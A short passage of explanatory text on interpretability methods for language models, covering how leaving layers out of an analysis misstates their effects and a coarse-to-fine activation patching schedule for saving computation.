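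Leaving a layer out of an analysis can also misrepresent the layers that remain. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighboring layers partly reverse each other's updates in five of seven model families. If one layer adds 1 to a token's score and the next subtracts 0.4, an analysis that includes only the first would overstate their combined effect by two thirds. The neurons that suppress tokens in the last layers create the same problem on a larger scale. If the analysis omits them, a researcher might explain a candidate token that those neurons later suppress.

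With a 50-token prompt and an 80-layer model, patching each token at each layer takes 4,000 runs. Patching the hidden states at every eighth layer first takes 500 runs, and is a safer way to save computation than choosing layers by rank. A hidden state contains the effects of all the layers before it, so if the recovery score changes between two of these points, something relevant happened in the layers between them, whatever their rank. The next step is to patch every layer in that range. This method can miss a change that one layer makes and another reverses within the same eight layers, so it's worth repeating the first step with the points shifted by four layers.
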